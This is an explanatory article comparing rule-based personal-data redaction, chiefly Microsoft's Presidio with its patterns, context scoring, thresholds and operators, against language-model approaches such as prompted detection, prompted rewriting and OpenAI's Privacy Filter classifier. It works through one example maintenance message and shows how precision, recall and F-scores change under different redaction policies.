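# Removing personal data from text: rule-based PII tools compared with language models

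## What redaction of personal data is and how it is scored

Redaction of personal data is the removal or replacement of the parts of a text that could identify someone. Software for it is older than language models. In the 1990s, Sweeney's Scrub system redacted medical records using pattern templates and lists of known names. More free text now leaves the place where it was written. A support ticket, a CV or a doctor's letter may go to an AI service for a summary, or end up in a log, a shared research dataset or a new model's training data.

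*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company sends a prompt to an AI provider, the provider receives a copy, the company's application logs keep another, and the monitoring tools that record prompts for debugging keep a third. The copies all have to be protected and eventually deleted, so the paper recommends redacting prompts before sending them, not only before logging them. With training data, the worry is that a model will memorise it. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can reproduce passages from their training data, and concludes that nobody can currently guarantee that a sensitive passage will stay out of a model's output. Shared datasets need redaction because strangers will read them. For *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), a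 study of 1,000 tutoring sessions, the platform's own rules required it to remove personal data before sharing the sessions.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

The usual American term for such data is personally identifiable information, or PII. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *PII*, defines it as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, "either alone or when combined with other information" that can be linked to that person. A US government page, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, adds that the definition is not tied to any single category of information, and that agencies must assess the risk case by case.

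The phrase "alone or when combined" covers the two main kinds of identifier. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number, email address or bank account, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, which many papers call a "quasi-identifier", does so only together with others. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) lists gender, nationality, employer, city of residence and date of birth among its examples. It also cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population.

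No list of indirect identifiers can be complete. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lists 18 types of identifier to remove, and people use that list well outside medicine because it is easy to apply. But *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council-run block with a broken lift. A neighbour would know at once who the patient was, but nobody would think to put that type of data on a list.

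The division also matters legally. Ford and colleagues explain that under UK and EU law, text without direct identifiers is still personal data if someone could work out who the person is. Data protection law exempts only anonymous data, meaning data from which identification is unlikely by any means that somebody might reasonably use. Krčo and colleagues note that the UK standard for health data sets a threshold for this, requiring at least five possible matches for an attacker who knows all the recorded attributes. An organisation may therefore have the same legal duties even after a tool has removed every name and phone number.

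### An example message

Suppose an employee sends this to a company's maintenance desk:

> This is Ines Halvorsen at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on (901) 555-4821 or ask for my colleague Jack. I am the only night trainer with epilepsy.

The company wants a language model to turn the message into a work order for a repair crew. This is the downstream task, meaning whatever the text is used for after redaction. For this task, the model needs only the place (the Memphis depot), the date (17 April) and the machine (a pallet jack, a hand-operated truck for moving pallets, with a faulty brake). The crew may want the phone number later, but the company can keep that on its own system.

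The full name and the phone number are direct identifiers. "Jack" is only a first name, but at a known depot it probably identifies one man, who did not write the message or agree to appear in it. The last sentence contains no name or number, but anyone who works at the depot can tell from it who is writing. It also discloses a medical condition, which EU law specially protects. If a tool masked only "epilepsy", a reader would still learn that one night trainer differs from all the others in some respect, which might be enough to identify the writer at a small depot.

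Pilán and colleagues count places and dates as indirect identifiers, but nobody can send the crew without knowing "Memphis" and "17 April". Yashwant and colleagues faced the same problem with CVs and deliberately kept city and state, since a city does not identify anyone on its own. A sensible policy for this message would likewise keep the place, the date and the machine, and remove the name, the number, the mention of the colleague and the clue in the last sentence. What remains describes somebody at the Memphis depot who uses a pallet jack.

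Organisations could reasonably disagree about what to redact. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 85 people's redactions of documents with the benchmark's own labels. Agreement was 89.4% on items the benchmark treats as sensitive everywhere, 94.1% on text it treats as safe, and 47.7% on items whose sensitivity depends on context. This disagreement affects any redaction tool's score, because someone must first decide what the correct redactions are.

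### Families of method

Tools find or remove personal data in five main ways:

- **Patterns** match the form of the text with regular expressions (formal search patterns), word lists and checksums. A pattern for US phone numbers finds "(901) 555-4821".
- **Named-entity recognition (NER)** uses a trained model to label names of people, places and organisations, so it can find "Ines Halvorsen" without having her on a list.
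- **Token classifiers** give every word piece a label in one pass and generate no text. Many NER models work this way too, but the PII versions learn from examples of phone numbers, addresses and the like.
- **Prompted detection** gives a general language model written instructions and asks it to return the sensitive spans (a span is a continuous stretch of text), which ordinary code then replaces.
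- **Prompted rewriting** asks the language model for a new version of the text, in which the last sentence might become "I work at the depot".

Prompted detection and prompted rewriting are both forms of large language model (LLM) sanitisation. Brynjólfsson and colleagues use "redaction" only for masking chosen characters and treat rewriting as a different technique, but much of the literature uses the term more loosely.

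Presidio, an open-source toolkit whose maintainers work at Microsoft, is better described as a hybrid, the term Zhou and colleagues use, than as a rule-based system. *PIIBench* (2026) labels it "Rule-based", *GLiNER Guard* (2026) uses it as the example of a rule-based system, and so does the abstract of Zafar and Nowaczyk's *Mind the Gap* (2026). That label is fair for card numbers, which Presidio detects with a pattern match and a checksum, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*. But as Zafar and Nowaczyk explain, Presidio's default set-up uses a trained model from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find named entities, including people's names. The label matters because people expect rules to behave predictably, and Yashwant and colleagues found that the spaCy model tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

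### What goes in the gap

After finding a span, a tool can delete or replace it. The table shows the example message redacted in five replacement styles under the policy above.

| Style | The message afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | This is at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on or ask for my colleague. I am. |
| Plain placeholder | This is [PERSON] at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on [PHONE] or ask for my colleague [PERSON]. I am [DETAIL]. |
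| Numbered placeholder | This is [PERSON_1] at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on [PHONE_1] or ask for my colleague [PERSON_2]. I am [DETAIL_1]. |
| Surrogate | This is Clara Whitford at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on (901) 555-0136 or ask for my colleague Owen. I am the only day trainer with asthma. |
| Generalisation | This is an employee at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on a Memphis number or ask for a colleague. I work at the depot and have a health condition. |

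A placeholder is a tag that replaces removed text. Numbering the tags distinguishes Ines from Jack and lets the company put the real phone number back into the finished work order. But each number identifies a string of text rather than a person. In the scheme of Yashwant and colleagues, a full name becomes [PERSON_1], and the same person's first name alone later in the text becomes [PERSON_2].

A surrogate is a realistic invented value that replaces a real one of the same type. Ford and colleagues describe using surrogates in medical records, an approach called "hidden in plain sight". If the tool misses a real name, the reader cannot tell it from the invented ones around it. Generalisation replaces a detail with a vaguer one.

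*Presidio Anonymizer*, the documentation for the replacement module of Microsoft's Presidio, uses "redact" only to mean deletion. The default operation is "replace", which writes a tag such as `<PHONE_NUMBER>`. Other operations overwrite characters with a symbol, hash the value, or encrypt it, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the encryption.

### Counting the errors

A redaction tool can fail in two directions. A leak is personal data that is still in the text after redaction. Over-redaction is the removal of text that was not sensitive, or that the policy meant to keep. Suppose a tool returns this:

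> This is [PERSON] at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet [PERSON] failed on [DATE]. Call me on [PHONE] or ask for my colleague [PERSON]. I am the only night trainer with epilepsy.

The crew no longer knows the date or the machine, and Ines's colleagues can still recognise her. An evaluator scores the output by comparing each item with the policy.

| Item | Policy | Tool | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
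| Ines Halvorsen | remove | removed | true positive |
| (901) 555-4821 | remove | removed | true positive |
| Jack (the colleague) | remove | removed | true positive |
| the only night trainer with epilepsy | remove | kept | false negative (leak) |
| jack (in "pallet jack") | keep | removed | false positive |
| 17 April | keep | removed | false positive |

That makes three true positives (TP), one false negative (FN) and two false positives (FP). Recall is the share of the personal data that the tool found. Precision is the share of what the tool marked that was personal data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low.

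- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3 / 4 = 0.75
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3 / 5 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is questionable for privacy because a leak usually does more harm than a date removed unnecessarily. Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* recommends the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall: 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall). The example has an F2 score of about 0.71.

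All of these figures depend on the evaluator's earlier decisions, including the choice of policy. Under a stricter policy that removed every date and every place smaller than a state, "17 April" would become a true positive and "Memphis" a leak. The same output would then score 0.80 on precision and 0.67 on recall.

The matching rule matters as much. Suppose the tool had marked only "Halvorsen" and left "Ines" in the text. *PIIBench* requires the exact span and the right type, so it would count the partial match as both a false positive and a false negative, and F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. Zafar and Nowaczyk accept any overlap with the true span if the type is right, so F1 would stay at 0.67 even though "Ines" was still readable. They acknowledge that their rule gives an optimistic upper bound on real redaction.

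Instead of comparing spans, Yashwant and colleagues search the redacted text for each sensitive value, as a whole word and ignoring case. They separately count how many of the terms that must survive remain exactly as written. If those terms are "Memphis", "brake", "pallet jack" and "17 April", the output above keeps two of four, which is more useful to the maintenance desk than a precision of 0.60. However, a perfect redaction of this message, which removes the colleague's name and keeps "pallet jack", would count as a leak because the search would still find "jack".

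Scoring also needs a rule for repeated mentions. If Ines had signed the message "Ines" and the tool had missed the signature, a count of mentions would show one miss among several hits. Pilán and colleagues count an entity as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it, since one unmasked mention is enough to identify the person. They also report recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers. In their worked example, a short invented passage from a court case, two annotators each marked the applicant's name and the case number as direct identifiers, making four marks. Presidio masked the name but missed the case number, which is public and would have let anyone look the applicant up. Its direct recall was therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

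Even when recall is calculated separately for each group, it weighs every item within a group equally. In the example above, recall would still be 0.75 if the tool had caught the last sentence and leaked "Jack" instead, although the harm to Ines would be far smaller. Krčo and colleagues instead measure risk by having a language model read the redacted text and try to infer facts about the person. If it recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1. If it recovers only indirect ones, they use US census data to estimate how many people share that combination and treat the person as identified when the number is below five.

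## How Presidio finds and replaces personal data

Presidio divides the work between two modules. The analyser reads a text and returns a list of findings, each with a type (such as PERSON), a start and end position, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The anonymiser takes the text and the list and changes the characters at those positions. According to the source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the analyser always starts with language processing, then runs the recognisers, checks context words, removes duplicates, removes low-scoring findings, and applies the allow-list.

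### Tokens, lemmas and recognisers

The analyser first runs a language-processing model, by default one from spaCy, over the whole text. The model splits the text into tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), finds each token's lemma (its dictionary form) and labels the named entities. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* shows the log of a 2019 run on an invented sentence in which Bart Simpson gives a credit card number and a phone number. The lemma of "is" is "be", and the card number, 4095-2609-9393-4932, becomes seven tokens because spaCy splits it at the hyphens. spaCy labelled three entities: "Bart Simpson", "4095" and "425". Of these, Presidio reported only the name, because a bare number is not one of its types of personal data.

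Presidio then runs its recognisers, which each look for one or more types of personal data and are kept in a registry. A recogniser can use rules, a trained model or both, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*. Most of the built-in ones use patterns, and one passes on the entities that spaCy has already labelled. An organisation can replace spaCy with another model, run several models side by side, write its own recognisers, or add what Microsoft calls an "ad-hoc" recogniser to a single request. Every loaded recogniser runs unless the caller asks for particular types of data. Each one searches the original text separately, so two can match the same characters.

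### Patterns, base scores and checksums

A pattern recogniser contains one or more regular expressions, and whoever writes it gives each expression a base score. The score is a judgement of how specific the pattern is, not a measured probability. In the 2019 log, the card pattern is called "All Credit Cards (weak)" and has a base score of 0.3. It matches four groups of digits, with or without hyphens or spaces between them, if the first digits are ones that cards use, so it also matches many other long numbers.

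Presidio can use a checksum to decide whether a number is a card number. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others with the Luhn formula. The test doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten. Bart Simpson's card passes with a total of 90, and Presidio raised its score from 0.3 to 1.0. The log also lists the nearby word "credit" as a reason for the increase, but a context word adds only 0.35 by default, so the checksum must account for the jump to 1.0.

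One in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn test by chance, so a text with many numbers can produce false card matches. Computers often store times as milliseconds since 1970, and these timestamps currently have 13 digits and start with 1. The card pattern in the log matches such numbers. Presidio's *Changelog* lists a July 2025 fix that stopped the toolkit from mistaking 13-digit timestamps for credit cards.

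An identifier has a checksum only if its issuer built one in. Microsoft lists a checksum for international bank account numbers, UK health service numbers and Bitcoin addresses, but not for US passport, driving licence or Social Security numbers. For those, Presidio relies only on the pattern and the surrounding words.

### Context words and the ZIP code example

Microsoft's *Example 6* shows how surrounding words change a score. It builds a recogniser for US ZIP codes with a pattern that accepts five digits, optionally followed by a hyphen and four more. An invoice number or a mileage reading could match as well, so the base score is only 0.01. The recogniser also carries two context words, "zip" and "zipcode". Once all the recognisers have finished, a component called the context enhancer compares those words with the lemmas of the tokens near each finding. If one matches, the enhancer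 adds 0.35 to the score, and if the total is still under 0.4 it raises it to 0.4:

new score = max(base score + 0.35, 0.4)

Users can change both numbers. The documentation's four cases come out like this:

| Text | Setting | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| My zip code is 90210 | No context words | None | 0.01 |
| My zip code is 90210 | Context words "zip" and "zipcode" | 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.36, under the minimum | 0.40 |
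| My zip code is 90210 | The same, with the increase set to 0.45 | 0.01 + 0.45 = 0.46 | 0.46 |
| My code is 90210 | The caller supplies the column name "zip" | 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.36, under the minimum | 0.40 |

The last case is useful for databases, where the word that explains a number is often in the column heading rather than the cell. The phone number in the 2019 log gets its score of 0.85 the same way, from a base score of 0.5 plus 0.35 for the word "phone".

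The default enhancer compares single words, so "zip" works as a context term and "zip code" does not. Microsoft notes this limit and suggests that users who need phrases write their own enhancer. The limit matters little for ZIP codes, but more where only the whole phrase is distinctive. A recogniser for dates of birth would have to use "birth", which also appears in "place of birth" and "birth certificate". For Social Security numbers, the context word "security" would raise the score of a nine-digit number near "security desk".

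By default, a context word also counts when it appears inside a longer word, so "lic" (presumably included for "licence") matched "duplicate". The February 2026 release added a whole-word setting, but Presidio's maintainers kept substring matching as the default so that compounds such as "creditcard" would still count.

### The score threshold

The analyser now discards duplicates and every finding that scores below the threshold. The default threshold in Microsoft's code is 0, so by default the analyser discards nothing for a low score. The ZIP recogniser would report every five-digit number in a document with a score of 0.01, and the anonymiser would replace them all, because it replaces every finding it receives. A low base score prevents harmless numbers from being replaced only if someone has set a threshold above it.

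Software that builds on Presidio may set a minimum score for detections. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework for language-model applications, uses 0.35 in its Presidio component. That threshold would drop a bare five-digit number scored at 0.01 and keep a ZIP code with context scored at 0.4. Two teams using Presidio with the same recognisers can therefore get different redactions from the same text.

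### Allow-lists and deny-lists

The analyser's last step is to apply an allow-list of terms that Presidio should leave alone. This could correct the error that Yashwant and colleagues found in the maintenance message, where spaCy took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, but whether it does depends on the details of Microsoft's code.

In the default "exact" mode, the analyser compares the whole marked span with the entries on the allow list, and the comparison is case-sensitive. An entry "jack" therefore keeps the word for the machine in the text, while Presidio can still remove the name of the colleague, Jack. But if the model marked "pallet jack", the entry does not match and Presidio removes both words.

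In "regex" mode, the code treats each entry as a search pattern and looks for it anywhere inside the span, ignoring capitals by default. If an organisation switched to this mode so that "jack" would match "pallet jack", the same entry would leave the colleague's name in the text, along with any Jackson or Jackie.

A deny-list, by contrast, contains terms that Presidio should always treat as personal data. If the company loaded its staff directory into one, Presidio could find "Ines Halvorsen" without relying on a trained model. The list would not help with misspelled names or people outside the directory, and if matching ignored capitals, the entry "Jack" would also match the word in "pallet jack".

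Hospitals faced both problems long before Presidio. *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for clinical notes that combines patterns, lists of names, lists of safe words and a part-of-speech tagger (a statistical model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on). The researchers found 16,095 names in US census and Social Security data that were also medical terms or ordinary English words. Even after careful cleaning, their hospital's own lists of patient names covered only 80% of the names in the notes, partly because notes also mention relatives and contain misspelled names. On 2,000 notes from their hospital, Philter had a recall of 99.46% and a precision of 78.28%, so more than one in five of the words it removed were harmless. On a public set of 514 notes, its recall was 99.92% and its precision 78.58%, after the researchers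 reclassified items such as lone years and weekdays as safe. They traced most of the false alarms to the tagger, which often mislabelled capitalised words as names.

### Overlapping findings

The anonymiser must decide what to do when findings overlap, and Microsoft documents a rule for each case:

- If two findings cover the same characters, the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the choice is arbitrary.
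- If one finding lies inside another, the longer one wins, even with a lower score.
- If two findings overlap only in part, the anonymiser replaces both and puts the results side by side.

The second rule favours privacy. If one recogniser marks "Inigo" as a first name and another marks "Inigo Montoya" as a full name, the surname goes too, however unsure the second recogniser was. The third can produce odd text. In "I'm George Washington Square Park", one finding might be the president and another the park, and the output would then be `I'm <PERSON><LOCATION>.`

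### Operators

An operator is the action that the anonymiser performs on a finding, and each type of personal data can have its own. The default tags aren't numbered, so two different people both become `<PERSON>`. An organisation that wants numbered placeholders has to write a "custom" operator, a function that receives the value and returns the replacement. The "keep" operator leaves the value unchanged, and an optional operator fetches realistic medical surrogates from a Microsoft cloud service.

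The "mask" operator overwrites a chosen number of characters, counting from either end. If it masked the last four characters of Ines's phone number, the message would read "(901) 555-\*\*\*\*". This hides the line number but leaves the area code and exchange visible, and a small depot may not have many numbers that match.

Hashing turns a value into a fixed-length string that nobody can convert back directly. It protects short values poorly, because an attacker can hash every possibility and compare the results. A ten-digit US phone number, for example, has at most ten billion possibilities. Since February 2026, Presidio has by default added random data, called a salt, before hashing. The same phone number now gives a different string each time, which prevents this attack but also stops an analyst from seeing that two records belong to one caller. Organisations that need that link must supply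 their own salt of at least 16 bytes. The maintainers marked the new default as a breaking change, and it affects anyone who joined datasets on the old hashes.

To decrypt a value, the caller must give Presidio the key and the start and end positions of the encrypted string. In Microsoft's example, an encrypted name is 44 characters long. If a language model has summarised the text since it was encrypted, those positions are wrong, and the application has to find the encrypted strings again.

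### The maintenance message, part by part

Applied to Ines Halvorsen's message, the documented rules show how much depends on the trained model:

| Part of the message | What could find it | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines Halvorsen | The NER model | Remove |
| Memphis | The NER model | Keep |
| jack (in "pallet jack") | The NER model, by mistake | Keep |
| 17 April | A date pattern that allows a missing year, or the NER model | Keep |
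| (901) 555-4821 | The phone recogniser | Remove |
| Jack (the colleague) | The NER model | Remove |
| the only night trainer with epilepsy | Nothing | Remove |

Only the phone number and the date have a form that a pattern can match, and the policy keeps the date. The phone pattern in the 2019 log would not match this number, because it requires a hyphen, dot or space straight after the area code, and here a closing bracket comes first. The current recogniser adds custom logic, and Presidio's maintainers keep it up to date with phonenumbers, a library that parses and validates phone numbers.

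To follow the policy, the company would ask the analyser for two types only, PERSON and PHONE_NUMBER. That leaves "Memphis" and "17 April" alone without any allow-list. An exact allow-list entry for "jack" deals with the machine, if the model marks that word by itself. If the model also finds both names, the anonymiser's default operator turns the message into this:

> This is `<PERSON>` at the Memphis depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 17 April. Call me on `<PHONE_NUMBER>` or ask for my colleague `<PERSON>`. I am the only night trainer with epilepsy.

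No setting on the built-in recognisers would change the last sentence. The company could add "epilepsy" to a deny-list, but "the only night trainer" would remain.

### What is deterministic and what is learned

The patterns, checksums, context sums and threshold are all explicit rules, so the same text gives the same result every time if the settings and version are the same. Nobody wrote down the rule that the default spaCy model applies, but its parameters do not change between runs, so it should also label a given sentence the same way each time.

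The difference shows in the decision trace, a record that the analyser can return with its findings. For the phone number, the trace in Microsoft's example gives the regular expression, the base score of 0.5, the word "phone" and the 0.35 it added. An engineer who disagrees with that result can see which part to change and predict the effect. For Bart Simpson, the trace gives a score of 0.85 and the explanation "Identified as PERSON by Spacy's Named Entity Recognition". Here the engineer has no pattern to edit, but can retrain the model, replace it or work around it with lists.

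Norgeot and colleagues likewise argue that, with older tools, people can anticipate where rules will fail, while statistical systems behave less predictably on new data. They cite a 2006 competition whose best system, a statistical one, failed badly on notes from the same hospital that were not in the competition's collection.

Microsoft warns that traces show why Presidio detected something but not why it missed something, and for privacy the misses matter more. Logged traces are also sensitive because they include tokens and entities from the original text. The 2019 example contains Bart Simpson's name and every digit of the card. Logging is off by default, but an organisation that turns it on to audit its redaction makes another copy of the data it meant to remove.

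Presidio does not always give the same output for the same input. Its hashes now differ from run to run unless the user supplies a salt, and Microsoft calls the choice between two equally scored findings arbitrary. Upgrades also change results, so an organisation can expect repeatable output only if it keeps the same version of Presidio and the same models.

### Types that a default installation does not look for

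Microsoft's list of supported types, as it stood in January 2026, has 12 that apply worldwide and further ones for particular countries. Several common kinds of personal data are not on it:

- street addresses and US ZIP codes (the location type covers cities, regions, countries and natural features)
- ages and genders
- employers and job titles
- usernames, passwords and access keys
- medical conditions
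- an organisation's own staff, customer and case numbers

The last gap is a likely reason Presidio missed the court case number in the worked example from Pilán and colleagues. An organisation that knows the format of its own numbers can fill this gap with a few lines of code, much as in the ZIP example. Job titles and medical conditions have no fixed format, so detecting them requires a trained model or a long list of terms.

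A new installation also does not detect every type on the list. In July 2025, Presidio's maintainers switched off 11 country-specific recognisers by default because they produced false positives in English text. These included the recognisers for Australian tax file and Medicare numbers, India's Aadhaar identity number, Singapore's identity card number and the Spanish tax number. Anyone who needs them must turn them on. The maintainers have added other types since January 2026, including MAC addresses (identifiers of network hardware) in February and UK postcodes, passports and vehicle registrations in March. The March release also added a transformer model for clinical terms, which begins to address the gap for medical conditions.

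Microsoft warns on Presidio's home page that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information" and tells users to add other protections. Measurements of its accuracy on real text vary widely between studies.

### The project in late 2026

Presidio now offers recognisers that call large language models, so the two approaches overlap. Microsoft's *Language Model-based PII/PHI Detection (Experimental Feature)* describes two options (PHI is protected health information). One uses Ollama, a program that runs open models on the organisation's own machines, and defaults to a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The other sends the text to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The local recogniser is off by default, and users must add the Azure one themselves. The *Presidio Analyzer package* page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists the feature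 as an optional extra.

These recognisers join the same registry as the others, and their findings go through the same later steps, with a minimum score of 0.5 in the default local set-up. What they detect depends on the model, the instructions and the examples in the prompt, so a user can ask for a type that no pattern could describe, such as a medical condition. They are less predictable than the rules, and with the Azure route the organisation must also trust a cloud service with the unredacted text.

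The project's home may also be changing. Beam's *data-privacy-stack/presidio*, a profile on a site that tracks open-source software, listed the code under an organisation called data-privacy-stack in August 2026. The project's documentation is still on Microsoft's site and gives a Microsoft support address, and PyPI's record for the March 2026 release shows that it was built from the repository microsoft/presidio. Microsoft's anonymiser package had two later releases, on 28 June and 22 July 2026. A team that installs Presidio automatically can check each new version's build record to see which repository it came from before using it on unredacted text.

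## How language models find and replace personal data

Presidio's built-in recognisers miss the clue "the only night trainer with epilepsy" in Ines Halvorsen's message. A large language model can find it if its instructions cover such details. The model learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text, and in doing so learns a good deal about what sentences mean.

An organisation can ask a language model to list the sensitive passages in a text, ask it to rewrite the whole text, or convert it into a classifier that labels text without generating any.

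### Prompted detection

For prompted detection, a program sends the model a prompt, which contains the instructions and the text, and requests the answer in a structured format such as JSON. For Ines's message the model might return this:

```
[
  {"text": "Ines Halvorsen", "type": "name"},
  {"text": "(901) 555-4821", "type": "phone"},
  {"text": "Jack", "type": "name"},
  {"text": "the only night trainer with epilepsy", "type": "detail"}
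]
```

The program searches the original message for each string the model listed and replaces it with a placeholder. The rest of the message stays exactly as Ines wrote it.

*CAPID* (2026), which deals with personal data in texts that people ask a language model about, includes a prompt of this kind. The prompt contains a text and a question, and lists 15 types of personal data, including names, locations, health, beliefs and appearance. For each item it finds, the model must return the type and a 1 if the item matters to the question or a 0 if it doesn't. If the question were "Which machine needs repair, and where?", a good answer would give "Memphis" a 1, and a program could then keep that word in the text.

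The lookup can go wrong because a list like the one above gives each string but not its position. As with a deny-list, a search for "Jack" that ignores capitals also removes the "jack" from "pallet jack". If the model reformats the phone number as "901-555-4821", an exact search finds nothing and the real number stays in the message.

One way around this is to prompt the model for character positions, though language models process text in word pieces and often miscount characters. Another is to have the model copy out the text with tags around the sensitive parts, then have the program strip the tags and check that the rest matches the original. OpenAI (2026) used both formats when it had a large model label training data. Brynjólfsson and colleagues instead gave large models a file-editing tool and told them to edit the document. Their program intercepted each edit and converted it into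 a span, which worked better than requesting the redactions in an ordinary prompt.

### Prompted substitution

In prompted substitution, the model returns the whole text with surrogates in place of the personal data. Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, applied this method to a public collection of customer-service conversations. They ran two open models on their own machines, GPT-oss with 20 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and DeepSeek-r1 with 7 billion.

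The one-paragraph instruction requires the model to replace words that correspond to "numbers and nouns, such as names". The list that follows includes usernames, emails, phone numbers, addresses and "other data". The model must replace every number, including dates and codes, with a realistic one of the same type. In the three examples given, "John Doe" becomes "David Smith", one email address becomes another, and "762991, 1st" becomes "951910, 2nd". The model must not omit any text or add any explanation.

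Applied to the maintenance message, this instruction might produce the following:

> This is Clara Whitford at the Denver depot. The brake on my pallet jack failed on 23 May. Call me on (614) 555-7390 or ask for my colleague Owen. I am the only night trainer with epilepsy.

The repair crew would now go to the wrong city. Nothing in this message shows that "Denver" and "23 May" are false, whereas a placeholder would at least show that something is missing. Replacing numbers also breaks the relations between them, so the items on an invoice would no longer add up to its total.

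The instruction from Albanese and colleagues to replace every number catches the account and order numbers in the conversations, whatever their format. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) also uses prompted rewriting, but aims to distinguish personal numbers from harmless ones. Its benchmark pairs sentences in which the same digits are personal in one and harmless in the other. For example, 668775937744 is part of a payment card number in one sentence and a count of pen strokes in an artwork in the other. A model following the instruction from Albanese and colleagues should replace both.

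The instruction's phrase "such as names" does not make clear which nouns the model should replace. Read literally, the instruction covers "brake", "depot" and "epilepsy". It does not mention indirect identifiers, and a model that replaced only names and numbers would leave Ines's last sentence unchanged. The researchers measured recall but not precision, so their privacy score does not count the harmless words that the model changed.

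They also sent the model one utterance at a time, to imitate a live chat. The paper lists consistency across a conversation among its contributions, but the published prompt contains only the current utterance, with no record that Ines became Clara two lines earlier. The model also doesn't return a list of its replacements, so a company that wanted the real phone number back would have to match it to the fake one by comparing the original text with the edited version.

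### Privacy Filter: a language model turned into a classifier

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that runs on a laptop or in a web browser. It began as a small generative model similar to the company's gpt-oss models. Its last layer originally scored every word piece in the vocabulary as a possible next one. OpenAI replaced that layer with one that scores 33 labels for each word piece in the text.

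OpenAI also changed the model to use text on both sides of each word, where a generative model uses only the text before it. Privacy Filter's layers use up to 128 word pieces on each side, so in "Halvorsen called about the brake" the verb can help to identify the name before it. The company then trained the converted model on labelled examples. Where public data had no labels, OpenAI prompted a model from the GPT-5 family to detect and label the personal data.

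Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active for each word piece. The inactive parameters belong to sub-networks called experts, and each layer passes a word piece through only four of them. Brynjólfsson and colleagues list 179 million active parameters, presumably because they counted differently.

The model looks for eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
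| `private_person` | Names of private people, including usernames that identify someone |
| `private_address` | A specific location associated with a private person |
| `private_email` | Email addresses for personal use or that identify a private person |
| `private_phone` | Phone numbers associated with a private person |
| `private_url` | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience |
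| `private_date` | Dates of birth and other dates that identify a private person |
| `account_number` | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| `secret` | Passwords, access keys and other credentials |

Privacy Filter's category definitions determine which details count as private. A museum's phone number is not a `private_phone`, and 17 April, the day a brake failed, should not count as a `private_date`. Privacy Filter covers street addresses and passwords, which a default Presidio installation does not detect, but it has no category for medical conditions, jobs or employers, so it would probably leave the last sentence of Ines's message unchanged.

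### How the decoder chooses spans

Each of the eight categories has four labels, for a word piece that begins a span, continues it, ends it or forms a whole span by itself. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33.

The model scores all 33 labels for every word piece in one pass. Picking the best label for each piece separately can give nonsense, such as an end with no beginning. Privacy Filter therefore uses a Viterbi decoder, an algorithm that finds the best-scoring sequence of labels for the whole text and considers only valid sequences. The score of a sequence is:

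score = start term + sum of the label scores + sum of the transition terms + end term

A transition term is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. In this example with invented numbers, the model gives these scores to the two words of Ines's name. Each word counts as one piece, and the other terms are zero.

| Word | Ordinary | Begin | End | Single |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
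| Ines | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Halvorsen | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The best label for "Ines" on its own is "ordinary" and the best for "Halvorsen" on its own is "end", but "end" cannot follow "ordinary". Of the valid sequences, ordinary–ordinary scores 2.5, ordinary–single scores 3.1 and begin–end scores 4.8, so the decoder chooses begin–end and marks the full name.

Users can adjust six settings that change the transition terms, including one that makes it easier or harder to start a span. Suppose the colleague "Jack" scores 2.0 as ordinary text and 1.7 as a single-word name, while the "jack" in "pallet jack" scores 2.0 and 1.6. With no bonus for starting a span, the decoder leaves both words in the message, exposing the colleague's name. A bonus of 0.35 raises the name scores to 2.05 and 1.95, so the decoder removes only the colleague's name. A bonus of 0.5 raises both above 2.0, so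 the decoder also removes the "jack" in "pallet jack", and the crew no longer knows which machine is broken. In a real document, some harmless words will score higher than some names, and no setting will separate them.

Presidio's threshold similarly trades recall against precision, but it can only discard findings. Privacy Filter's settings can also add new spans and lengthen existing ones.

### Changing what counts as sensitive

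Suppose the company decides that messages may include outside contractors' phone numbers but not employees'. No pattern can distinguish the two. With prompted detection or substitution, the company adds a sentence to the prompt, and the new policy applies from the next request. It should still test the new prompt, because a change in wording can also affect how the model handles other types of data.

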